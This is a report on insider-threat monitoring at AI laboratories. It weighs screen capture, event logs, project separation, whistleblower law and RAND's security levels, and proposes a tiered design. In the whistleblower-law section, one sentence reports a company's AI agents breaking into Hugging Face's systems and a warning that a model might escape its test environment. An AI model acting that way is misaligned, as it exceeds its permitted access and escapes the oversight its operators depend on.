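Studies of other workers suggest that monitoring may make it harder to recruit and keep staff. In the experiment by Holt and colleagues, people were less likely to say they would accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring. But they were judging an imaginary company, and a real offer from a leading AI laboratory would be harder to turn down. Ethical Systems also cites research that links electronic monitoring to higher staff turnover, perhaps because monitoring lowers job satisfaction.

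There seems to be no public evidence on AI laboratories themselves, such as a count of resignations or a survey of candidates who turned down jobs. Nobody could isolate the effect of MCI in Meta's turnover figures, because the company laid off about 8,000 people and moved some 7,000 more to new AI teams in the same months. One person who had recently left Meta complained to the BBC about the program but didn't give it as the reason for leaving.

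AI researchers could react more strongly to monitoring than other workers, because rivals are eager to hire them. But those rivals probably monitor their staff too, so someone who wanted to escape monitoring might have to go to a university or a small startup and give up access to a large training cluster.

A laboratory would struggle to detect a moderate effect on retention even in its own records. Suppose it employs 1,000 researchers, 100 leave in a normal year, and monitoring raises that to 120. A gap of 20 or more between two years would arise by chance about one time in seven. The laboratory could learn more by introducing monitoring in some teams a few months before others and surveying both groups anonymously. It could also ask candidates who decline an offer whether monitoring affected their decision.

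Each extra resignation also adds to the risk of theft, which is most common around the time people leave. If three of every 500 leavers steal, as assumed earlier for an invented company, 20 more leavers a year would mean about one extra theft every eight years. Losing the researchers would usually do the company more harm than the added thefts.

### Positive deterrence

CERT has worked on "positive deterrence", which means reducing insider risk by supporting people and treating them fairly, so that they want to protect their employer. Andrew Moore and colleagues set out the idea in a 2016 report, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. They focus on whether people are absorbed in their work, feel connected to their colleagues and believe that the organization supports them. They regard positive incentives as a complement to monitoring.

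This approach is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Support could be linked to low misconduct because supportive employers also hire more carefully, or because organizations with few problems find it easier to be supportive. A convincing test would require changing how some teams treat their staff but not others, then waiting for thefts that may occur once in several years.

At an AI laboratory, positive deterrence could start with credit for research. Some insiders in CERT's cases took work because they felt it was theirs. A researcher whose name disappears from a paper, or whose project goes to another team without explanation, has reason to feel the same way. Settling such disputes quickly and fairly might remove the motive to take work before any software could detect it. Confidential help with debts or family trouble could also reduce the risk, since these problems can make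 people easier for an outsider to pressure.

Most of these measures are worth having for other reasons, so a laboratory can adopt them without strong evidence that they improve security. But it must keep them separate from monitoring. If a manager asks an engineer how she is coping and then passes her answer to the security team as a warning sign, her colleagues will stop answering honestly.

Treating employees well does little to stop someone who joined to steal or who wants to found a rival company. Ding's pitch to investors in Beijing suggests that he was ambitious, and better treatment probably wouldn't have changed that.

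## Who controls the monitoring, and can staff still report wrongdoing?

Searches of monitoring records can identify employees who have warned a regulator as well as thieves, so it matters who is allowed to run them. Some laws forbid employers to punish employees for such warnings, but in the United States these laws cover few AI staff, and they rarely cover disclosures to the press. A laboratory can lower the risk to whistleblowers by restricting access to its monitoring archive and having someone outside the security team approve searches for the source of a leak.

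### Why the archive needs its own protection

A laboratory that records screens makes a second copy of many of its secrets. If the software takes a screenshot every 30 seconds, 1,000 researchers produce 960,000 images in an eight-hour day. Some will show passwords, messages to doctors, legal advice and unpublished research. Access controls normally keep one project's documents away from another project's staff, but the archive holds documents from every project. An intruder or a dishonest analyst with access to the archive could therefore see more than most researchers are allowed to.

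Legal advice is especially sensitive. If an engineer writes to her own lawyer about whether to report her employer, an analyst who reads the message learns that she is considering a report before she has made one.

US agencies must let only authorized people see the methods of user activity monitoring, such as its triggers, and the resulting recordings, which could embarrass or harm the people in them. According to the National Insider Threat Task Force, most agencies have insider-threat staff sign non-disclosure agreements that set out acceptable uses of the data, and some also keep the data on a separate private network. The Task Force wants recordings to carry the highest classification of any system they came from. By the same logic, a laboratory should restrict a screenshot of a model design as tightly as the design itself.

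The administrators who run the storage should not be able to read the recordings, and the analysts who read them should not be able to delete them. An analyst could start with only the alert and the event log, then have to give a written reason and get a colleague's approval before opening screen images or messages. The Task Force similarly suggests higher standards for more intrusive data, and says agencies should consider requiring human review wherever a decision could harm someone.

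The system should also log every search analysts make, in a place where they can't alter the record, because analysts can be insider threats too. In 2025, US prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, with trying to pass secrets to a foreign government. Several agencies have supervisors, peers or outside staff review analysts' activity, a practice the Task Force calls "Watch the Watchers". A reviewer might look for searches that don't belong to any open case, or for an analyst who looks up their own manager.

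Short retention limits the damage if these controls fail. Deleting screen images after 30 days instead of a year would shrink the archive by more than 90%. A laboratory could still keep event logs for longer, in case it has to trace uploads like Linwei Ding's. It could keep older screen images only for open cases.

Finally, agencies must have someone review the whole program. The Task Force recommends reviewers with no ties to the program, often from the general counsel's or inspector general's office. A lawyer who advises the program doesn't help review it. A company's general counsel is a weaker choice, because the same person would defend the company if an employee sued over the monitoring. An outside auditor who reports to the board would be more independent, though the company would still pay the auditor.

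### OpenAI's reported search for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI's security team uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to look for the sources of press leaks. The Decoder relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the team reportedly gives the text to the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. The tool then finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them.

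It is not known whether the tool has ever caught anyone, how this version of ChatGPT differs from others, or who must approve a search. The Decoder notes that OpenAI engineers had recently presented an internal data-analysis agent that draws on Slack messages and Google Docs, and speculates that it could serve this purpose. The claim about the tool rests on a single anonymous source, and The Decoder's account includes no response from OpenAI.

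The method is plausible, because language models are good at tasks like matching an article to internal documents. But a list of people who had access to those documents doesn't establish who leaked. It would include everyone at the company if the information was in a Slack channel open to all staff, and it might omit the source if the reporter heard the information from someone who had been in a meeting.

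### One search, three people

Suppose an article quotes an AI company's internal report on a dangerous model. Of the 300 people who could open the report, 12 printed or copied it in the month before the article appeared. Nine did so for ordinary work. One gave it to the reporter, one gave it to a foreign intelligence officer, and one sent it to California's attorney general because she believed the company was hiding the danger.

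A search for copies returns all 12 names. Only one of these people caused the article, but the analyst can't tell which from the print records, so he starts reading their messages. He may find the spy by accident, but he may also find the third employee's emails to her lawyer, and then the company will know who reported it.

The company should call the FBI about the spy. It can probably dismiss the reporter's source, unless a law protects that disclosure. If a law protects the report to the attorney general, the company must not punish the employee who made it. Even if the company follows the law, her manager may treat her differently once he knows she made the report.

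### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who is covered | Where they can report | What they can report | Press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues who can investigate | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the act | Not covered |
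| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | The company's internal channel or the authorities | Breaches of the AI Act | Covered in limited conditions |
| Existing US federal law | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Specific wrongdoing, such as securities fraud | Generally not covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former staff and contractors | Inside the company or to the federal government | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to serious dangers | Apparently not covered |

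California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most capable AI models. Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible for the law's whistleblower protections. A safety researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an engineer who notices the same danger while maintaining the training cluster probably does not. California's general whistleblower law covers the engineer only if she reasonably believes that someone has broken the law.

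Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also give covered staff a way to report anonymously inside the company.

In Europe, the directive has protected reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers many more people than SB 53 does, but may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule. This gap is smaller for developers of the most powerful models, because the AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. An employee can go to the press if she has already reported to the authorities and they haven't acted within the time allowed, usually three months. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger, or that the authorities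 would fail to protect her or deal with the problem.

US federal law has no equivalent for AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Protections for private-sector staff generally apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's goes further. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, had warned the government that a model might escape its test environment.

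### Bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be a serious danger, even if nobody has broken the law, and people who report security weaknesses that could let a foreign government steal AI technology. An engineer who warned that her laboratory's monitoring didn't work would therefore have a good claim to protection. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

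Twenty-two groups endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in a letter, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

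The bill may have its best chance of passing as part of the annual defence bill. In June Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiations over the final text are still under way. It is unclear whether that text will include the amendment.

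A legislative package in the House of Representatives could instead reduce protection in California. For three years, or longer if Congress extends the period, it would override state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office says federal rules would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The June draft had its own whistleblower protections, so the effect on staff would depend on the final wording. Jay Obernolte, the other sponsor, said the pieces could be ready for a vote in December.

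### Secrets and lawful reports

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Their concern is reasonable. An engineer who copies a whole repository could call herself a whistleblower after the company catches her. Another might sincerely but wrongly believe that a model is dangerous, and if she publishes its design, the company can't make it secret again. No company could protect its secrets if the law excused every disclosure by someone who claimed a good motive.

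But these laws mostly protect reports to people who can investigate and keep a secret. Since 2016, for example, US trade-secret law has given people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover giving the same document to a newspaper. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, though Grassley's bill would protect some of those reports.

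The argument on the employees' side is that monitoring can deter lawful reports for the same reason that it deters theft. Employees can't see who reads their records. An engineer who wants to make a lawful report may have to reread a document, ask a colleague what it means and find a lawyer, and each step leaves a record that looks much like preparation for a leak. If she can't be sure that the law covers her, or that an analyst would recognize a protected report, it is safer for her to keep quiet.

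No one seems to have measured how often this happens at AI laboratories. There is better evidence about a different pressure, restrictive contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

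Employers and staff may also disagree about why someone lost a job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop theft by countries such as China. OpenAI later dismissed him. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the dismissal was unrelated to the memo, according to Digital Trends. Aschenbrenner has said the company accused him of leaking. Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute, and the company holds most of the records.

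### Reporting channels outside the monitoring

An anonymous web form doesn't hide an employee's identity if their work laptop records the screen while they fill it in. Turning off screen capture for that page helps only partly, because the event log may still show that the employee visited it and when. It would be safer to have an outside firm run the reporting channel, and to tell staff to use it from their own phones or computers.

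Documents are harder to hide because the engineer has to copy them before attaching them, and the copying leaves a trace on the company's systems. The channel could instead accept a document's title and page number. An outside investigator with access to the company's files could then fetch the document without revealing who had mentioned it. This works for internal reports, but an attorney general's office would have to request the document from the company.

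Exempting reporting channels from monitoring creates little risk that a thief will use them to move files out, if the exemption covers only the company's reporting channel and official government addresses, because a thief couldn't retrieve anything he sent there. Exempting journalists' addresses would be much riskier, since anyone can claim to be a journalist.

The government's model is imperfect. The National Insider Threat Task Force requires agencies to give employees a secure way to report colleagues to the insider-threat program, but doesn't require it to be anonymous. The minimum standards also let a senior official request records for the program from inspectors general, who receive many whistleblowers' complaints. A laboratory that wants staff to trust its reporting channel should bar the security team from the channel's records, except perhaps in a life-threatening emergency.

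OpenAI recently updated its policy for handling whistleblowers' complaints, and The Information judged it stronger than Anthropic's. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group, asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### Who should approve a leak investigation

An employer could require its security team to send a short request for approval before searching for a journalist's source. The approver would be someone outside both the security team and the department that the article embarrasses. The request would name the leaked facts, the documents to check and the period to cover. The approver would ask whether the disclosure might be lawful and whether a narrower search would do. An article about pay or working conditions needs particular care, because US labour law can protect staff who discuss these with reporters.

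The search could then proceed in stages. The analyst first sees how many people opened the documents, but not their names. He asks for names only if the list is short enough to be useful, and for messages only if other evidence points to a particular person. If he finds an employee's report to an authority, he stops, seals the record and tells the approver but not the employee's manager. Several US agencies already require insider-threat staff to consult whistleblower specialists during inquiries.

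The approval rule should cover searches of content but let the security team stop a transfer or suspend access immediately. A spy could keep copying files while the team waits for approval, and the team can cut off an account without reading anyone's messages, as Google did after the tip about Ding.

A compliant approver could still approve every request, but the record of requests would at least show when the company learned about a report. Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The log would help her case if it showed a search of her messages the week before her dismissal. It would help the company's case if it showed that nobody had searched them and that the managers who dismissed her didn't know about her report.

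## Which classified-network practices suit a private AI laboratory?

A private AI laboratory can adopt signed notice, individual accounts and limits on removable media with little change. File shadowing, screen capture, combined personnel and security review, and separation of projects are suitable in narrower forms. Routine keystroke recording and continuous background checks are unsuitable. Agencies benefit more from close monitoring because they also have clearances, government records and stronger criminal penalties, which a laboratory cannot obtain by buying monitoring software.

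### What agencies have that laboratories lack

An agency investigates people before they get onto a classified network and keeps checking on them afterwards. The National Insider Threat Task Force expects insider-threat programs to have access to polygraph reports. Some programs also seek notices from continuous evaluation, which searches government and commercial records for new information about clearance holders. Some agencies are arranging to ask one another about their former employees. A laboratory can check references and criminal records when it hires someone, but OpenAI can't expect Google to tell it that a former Google engineer had come under suspicion.

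Criminal law also gives agencies more leverage. Someone with a clearance can commit a crime just by keeping a secret document at home, and Perez-Lugones is charged with both retaining information and passing it on. An engineer who takes home a design document may only have broken her contract, unless prosecutors can prove, among other things, that it held a trade secret and that she meant to benefit someone other than her employer. Schulte was sentenced to 40 years, partly for other crimes, while Ding was sentenced to less than one year.

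Classified networks have few outside connections to monitor, whereas AI researchers download open-source code, rent computers from cloud companies and discuss their work on Slack. An agency also usually decides which computers people may use on its classified network, but a laboratory's monitoring software may have to run on Mac laptops, Linux servers and perhaps phones. The president can give the same order to every agency, and agencies can pass it on to contractors. A laboratory, however, has staff in several countries, and the technicians who maintain its rented computers work for other companies.

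Laboratories have some freedoms that agencies lack. Government investigators often tell employees that they needn't answer questions that could incriminate them and that the agency won't discipline them solely for refusing. This "Garrity warning" comes from constitutional limits on government that don't bind private employers. In most of the United States, a private employer can dismiss an engineer who refuses to explain an upload.

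These differences matter most after an alert. An agency's analyst can check a suspicious explanation against border and financial records, while a laboratory's analyst can read the logs and ask the person and their manager. A laboratory that copied the government's recording practices without this ability to resolve alerts would impose most of the same intrusion on its staff but benefit less.

### Nine practices compared

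The verdicts below are for a laboratory's ordinary research network in the United States. European offices would need to narrow several of them further.

| Practice | Function | What it depends on | Verdict and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed notice | Tells staff what the company records; may deter theft | A specific description, kept up to date | Adopt. It costs little and strengthens the company's legal position |
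| Attribution to a person | Ties each action to one person | Separate accounts for people and AI agents | Adopt. Investigations need it, and it reveals little about private life |
| File shadowing | Follows a document after someone renames or moves it | A defined set of protected documents | Adapt. Limit it to protected folders, and don't expect it to follow pasted text |
| Keystroke capture | Records what people type, including passwords | Strong legal authority and a very secure archive | Avoid as a routine measure. Other controls do most of the same work |
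| Screen capture | Shows what someone read | Analysts with time and a reason to look | Adapt. Record briefly after a specific event, or during access to weights |
| Print and removable-media control | Stops or logs copying to paper and drives | Company-managed devices | Adopt. Few researchers need USB drives, though uploads need a separate control |
| Combined personnel and security review | Explains alerts with facts about the person's job | A personnel department that shares changes promptly | Adapt. Share roles, projects and leaving dates, but not health records or complaints |
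| Continuous background checks | Reveal arrests, debts and unreported travel | Official records and a clearance system | Avoid. Commercial records are thinner and would mostly flag innocent people |
| Separation of projects | Limits what one insider can take | Knowing who needs what | Adapt. Separate the most valuable projects and leave the rest open |

The one clear advantage of keystroke capture is that it can recover the password to an encrypted archive. A laboratory can get much of that benefit by blocking uploads of encrypted archives to personal accounts. If it later has concrete grounds to suspect one person, it can ask its lawyers whether to record that person's typing for a limited time.

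Continuous background checks would flag mostly innocent people, because few employees are thieves. Suppose a commercial service flags 3% of a laboratory's 2,000 staff in a year for arrests, lawsuits or bankruptcies. That is 60 people. If one employee in a thousand is a thief, at least 58 of the 60 are innocent, and the laboratory has learned about their divorces and debts for no good reason. A government agency has the same problem, but it has trained adjudicators and official records to help it sort the cases. A laboratory would do better to screen people once, when they first get access to model weights, and to ask them every year to declare outside jobs and business interests.

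Separating projects is the most useful practice in the table and the hardest to carry out. In a laboratory with 40 compartments, someone with access to only one could steal much less, but people who work on training methods often need results from several. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs.

An internal AI assistant can also defeat the separation by accident. If it can read every repository and answers questions from anyone, a researcher can learn the contents of documents they don't have permission to open. The assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

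### Why the contractor rules stop at the classified network

The US government already imposes insider-threat duties on private companies cleared to work with classified information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires such a contractor to set up an insider-threat program and put a cleared senior official in charge. The contractor must inspect its own security at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify the result to the government in writing. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes without notice, and a company that refuses a review can't keep its eligibility for classified work.

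The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, must apply these rules to the cleared companies it regulates. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* lists five minimum requirements: a senior official, an annual self-review, training, reporting of any insider threat, and user activity monitoring on any classified computer system. A company whose staff see classified information but keep none on its premises must meet the first four requirements but not the monitoring requirement. A laboratory whose cleared engineers do all their classified work at government sites could therefore comply fully without monitoring any of its own computers.

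If a laboratory keeps a classified system, the contractor rules require it to be able to monitor cleared engineers who log in to that system. The rules don't require any monitoring when the same engineers open the training code for the company's next commercial model, even though that code may be worth far more to a rival than anything on the classified system.

Guidance from DCSA (2016), the Pentagon agency that oversees contractors, counts harm to a company's own information as an insider threat only to the extent that it affects the company's duty to protect classified information. If a cleared engineer stole research code, the company would probably still have to report her, because the theft would cast doubt on whether she could be trusted with secrets. The rules probably wouldn't cover the same theft by a colleague without a clearance.

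The law firm Steptoe described the contractor requirements as "narrowly focused on classified contracts", though it suggested that companies might use the same program to help meet other rules on unclassified government information. The *Insider Threat Overlays* from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence apply only to organizations that must have an insider threat program under Executive Order 13587. A laboratory can borrow from all of these documents, and the Task Force believes its practices can also protect sensitive unclassified work, but nobody checks a company that adopts them voluntarily.

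Outside assessment may be the practice most worth borrowing. DCSA assesses whether contractors meet the minimum requirements, and its *Insider Threat* page describes a plan to also judge the maturity of their programs under five headings, one of which is user activity monitoring. AI laboratories face no similar assessment on their research networks.

### RAND's recommendations, 2024 and 2026

RAND, a nonprofit US research organization, published the best-known security recommendations for AI laboratories, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. The report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Insiders first appear at level 3, along with organized criminals. According to a summary by Irregular, one co-author's company, the report covers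 38 distinct attack methods.

RAND suggested that companies could start immediately by reducing the number of people with access to weights, setting up insider-threat programs and hiring outsiders to imitate attackers. Reducing access is still probably the best value, because it needs no new software and makes all later monitoring cheaper.

That advice suits weights better than research findings, which are harder to keep in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to findings and makes separating projects the central principle.

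| Level | Main additions against insiders |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | Sharing of sensitive research within the teams that need it; exit procedures; protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | An insider-threat program; software that flags unusual behaviour; DLP; no external removable media; formal compartments |
| 4 | Travel rules; reporting of relationships; compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice something odd |
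| 5 | Cleared staff or equivalent vetting; no remote work; living quarters on site |

Keystroke recording doesn't appear in the summary tables, although "insider-risk surveillance" at level 4 could include it. Clearance-style vetting is at the top level, where RAND expects companies to need government help. Most of the practices recommended here for a laboratory are at level 3 or below.

Level 3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Defences against an employee planted by a foreign state begin only at level 4, where compartments should restrict such a person to one area of research. A laboratory that met only level 3 could not claim to stop the foreign agents it warns its staff about.

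The levels also rest on expert judgement rather than measured results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 workshop participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, and on interviews with eight experts. The experts mostly agreed that strong security is burdensome, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the burden. Researchers would bear much of that burden but had little say in the discussion, since only one workshop participant's listed expertise was AI research.

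Official guidance for AI systems is less demanding so far. NIST (2026) circulated an outline of extra security controls for AI systems and asked whether it should assume that organizations already have its "moderate" set of general controls. Like FedRAMP's baselines, that set doesn't include session recording or two-person approval. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* suggests badge and biometric checks at computing facilities, with entry logs kept for 90 days. If upload logs had been kept for a similar period, they would not have shown most of what Ding took.

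### Promises and independent checks

The laboratories' published commitments overlap a good deal with RAND's advice. How closely the companies follow them is much less certain.

| Control | What the companies say | What outsiders know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval for access to weights | Anthropic and OpenAI both require approval from at least one other person | Both companies allow some exceptions, and the number is not public |
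| Insider-risk monitoring | Anthropic says it runs it; OpenAI says its security team has the relevant experience | Neither has said whether it records keystrokes or screens |
| Separation of research code | OpenAI says much of its most sensitive work is in restricted repositories | Current and former insiders described wide access; Hacktron says its researchers reached the main repository in July 2026 |
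| Reviews of internal tools | OpenAI says it now reviews their security regularly | Three people said it had not done so in the past |

Anthropic was unusually open about which insiders its 2025 standard excluded, but there appears to be no public audit of insider monitoring at either company. The known break-ins tested defences against outsiders, so they give only indirect evidence about defences against insiders.

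*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met RAND's security level 3 at the time. That may have been correct, but the claim was not the result of an audit. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, noted that the laboratories' actual levels are not public and said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. If any still do, monitoring the servers would miss those copies.

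RAND has outlined four ways to check or improve compliance. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or authorize particular developers for federal use. An industry group could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with more government help. Federal authorization is closest to the contractor system and would give companies a commercial reason to open their records to reviewers, but it would have little effect on a laboratory that didn't want federal customers.

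For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance, and vetting of staff with access to sensitive AI systems was also among the priorities. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI laboratories. The recommendation for audits still seems reasonable, because a company's own statements can't show whether its exceptions have become routine.

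Laboratories could also publish some useful figures without helping thieves, such as how many people can access model weights, how often staff use emergency access, and what share of an outside team's staged thefts succeeded.

### A design for 2,000 people

A hypothetical laboratory has 2,000 staff, 60 of whom can access the weights of its best models. These 60 include researchers, cluster engineers and the administrators of the storage and monitoring systems. Rank doesn't matter, so an executive is in the group only if they can open the weights.

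| Measure | 60 people with access to weights | Other 1,940 staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Covers session recording and event logs | Covers event logs |
| Content recording | Terminal text from every session with direct access to weights | None, except briefly after a specific event or with approval |
| Event logs | File access, printing and transfers to outside addresses | The same |
| Approval | A second person for access, and separate approval to move weights out | Needed only to join protected projects |
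| Vetting | Screening on joining the group; yearly declaration of outside interests | Screening when hired |
| Removable media | Blocked | Blocked unless the security team grants an exception |
| File shadowing | Protected folders | Protected folders |
| When someone resigns | Weight access ends that day; review of the past 180 days | Review of the past 60 days |

The laboratory keeps records of uploads to outside addresses for 24 months, long enough to reconstruct a case like Ding's, and deletes most other event logs sooner. Its offices in Munich and elsewhere in Europe keep a narrower set of records. People outside the security team approve any search of message content.

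If each of the 60 people spends an hour a day in a recorded session, the laboratory records 15,000 hours a year. Recording every employee's screen all day would produce four million hours. Reviewers can read 5% of those 15,000 hours, or 750 hours, in less than half of one person's working year. They also read every session that used emergency access.

For everyone else, the main trigger is a transfer from a protected folder or project to a personal account. If it flags 20 people a month and an analyst spends half an hour on each, the reviews take 120 hours a year. The analyst starts by asking each person privately what the transfer was for.

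The design has some weak points. A list of the 60 people in the group would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, so the laboratory has to protect it. The group must also include everyone with access to any copy of the weights, even old checkpoints and compressed versions, or someone outside it could take one. Cloud technicians aren't laboratory employees, so the laboratory's contract with the cloud provider must give it logs of their access.

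### The case for watching everyone equally

The best argument for uniform monitoring is that most thieves would probably be outside the group of 60 with access to weights. If one person in a thousand steals in a given year, the laboratory has an average of two thieves a year among its 2,000 staff. If access to weights doesn't change the odds, the group of 60 has an average of only 0.06 a year, or about one thief every 17 years. Monitoring that group most closely would therefore leave 97% of the thieves under lighter rules.

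The known cases support this argument, since neither Ding nor Li is known to have taken weights from his employer. If most staff were monitored more lightly, a thief could also learn which records to avoid. Monitoring everyone equally might even seem fairer, because nobody would feel singled out.

Uniform monitoring is clearly better for event logs, so under this design the laboratory collects the same file and transfer records from everyone. It can then follow up a tip about any of the 2,000 people, including someone nobody had suspected before.

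Recording everyone's screens and keystrokes might be worth the cost. If event logs expose half of the 1.94 thieves a year outside the group, and recording everyone's content would expose another quarter of them, the recording would catch about one extra thief every two years. If it cost an extra $5 million a year, the laboratory would pay roughly $10 million for each additional thief, which a company that had spent billions on research might consider cheap.

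But many of those exposures would come after the secrets had left the company, when screen images are more useful for proving a case than for preventing a loss. The archive would also hold images of every project in the company, which would undo much of the benefit of keeping projects separate. European law would rule out routine recording for part of the staff. The same $5 million could instead pay people to sort research into compartments and close forgotten accounts, which would limit what any thief could reach, including one who never set off an alert.

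So the tiered design seems better for most laboratories, but the decision depends on the assumed extra quarter, which nobody has measured. A laboratory could estimate it by asking 20 volunteers outside the weight group to steal marked documents over a few months, using any method they liked. It would record their screens with their consent. One team of analysts would see only the event logs, and another would also see the screen recordings. If the second team caught many more of the thefts early enough to stop them, the laboratory would have a good reason to record more people.
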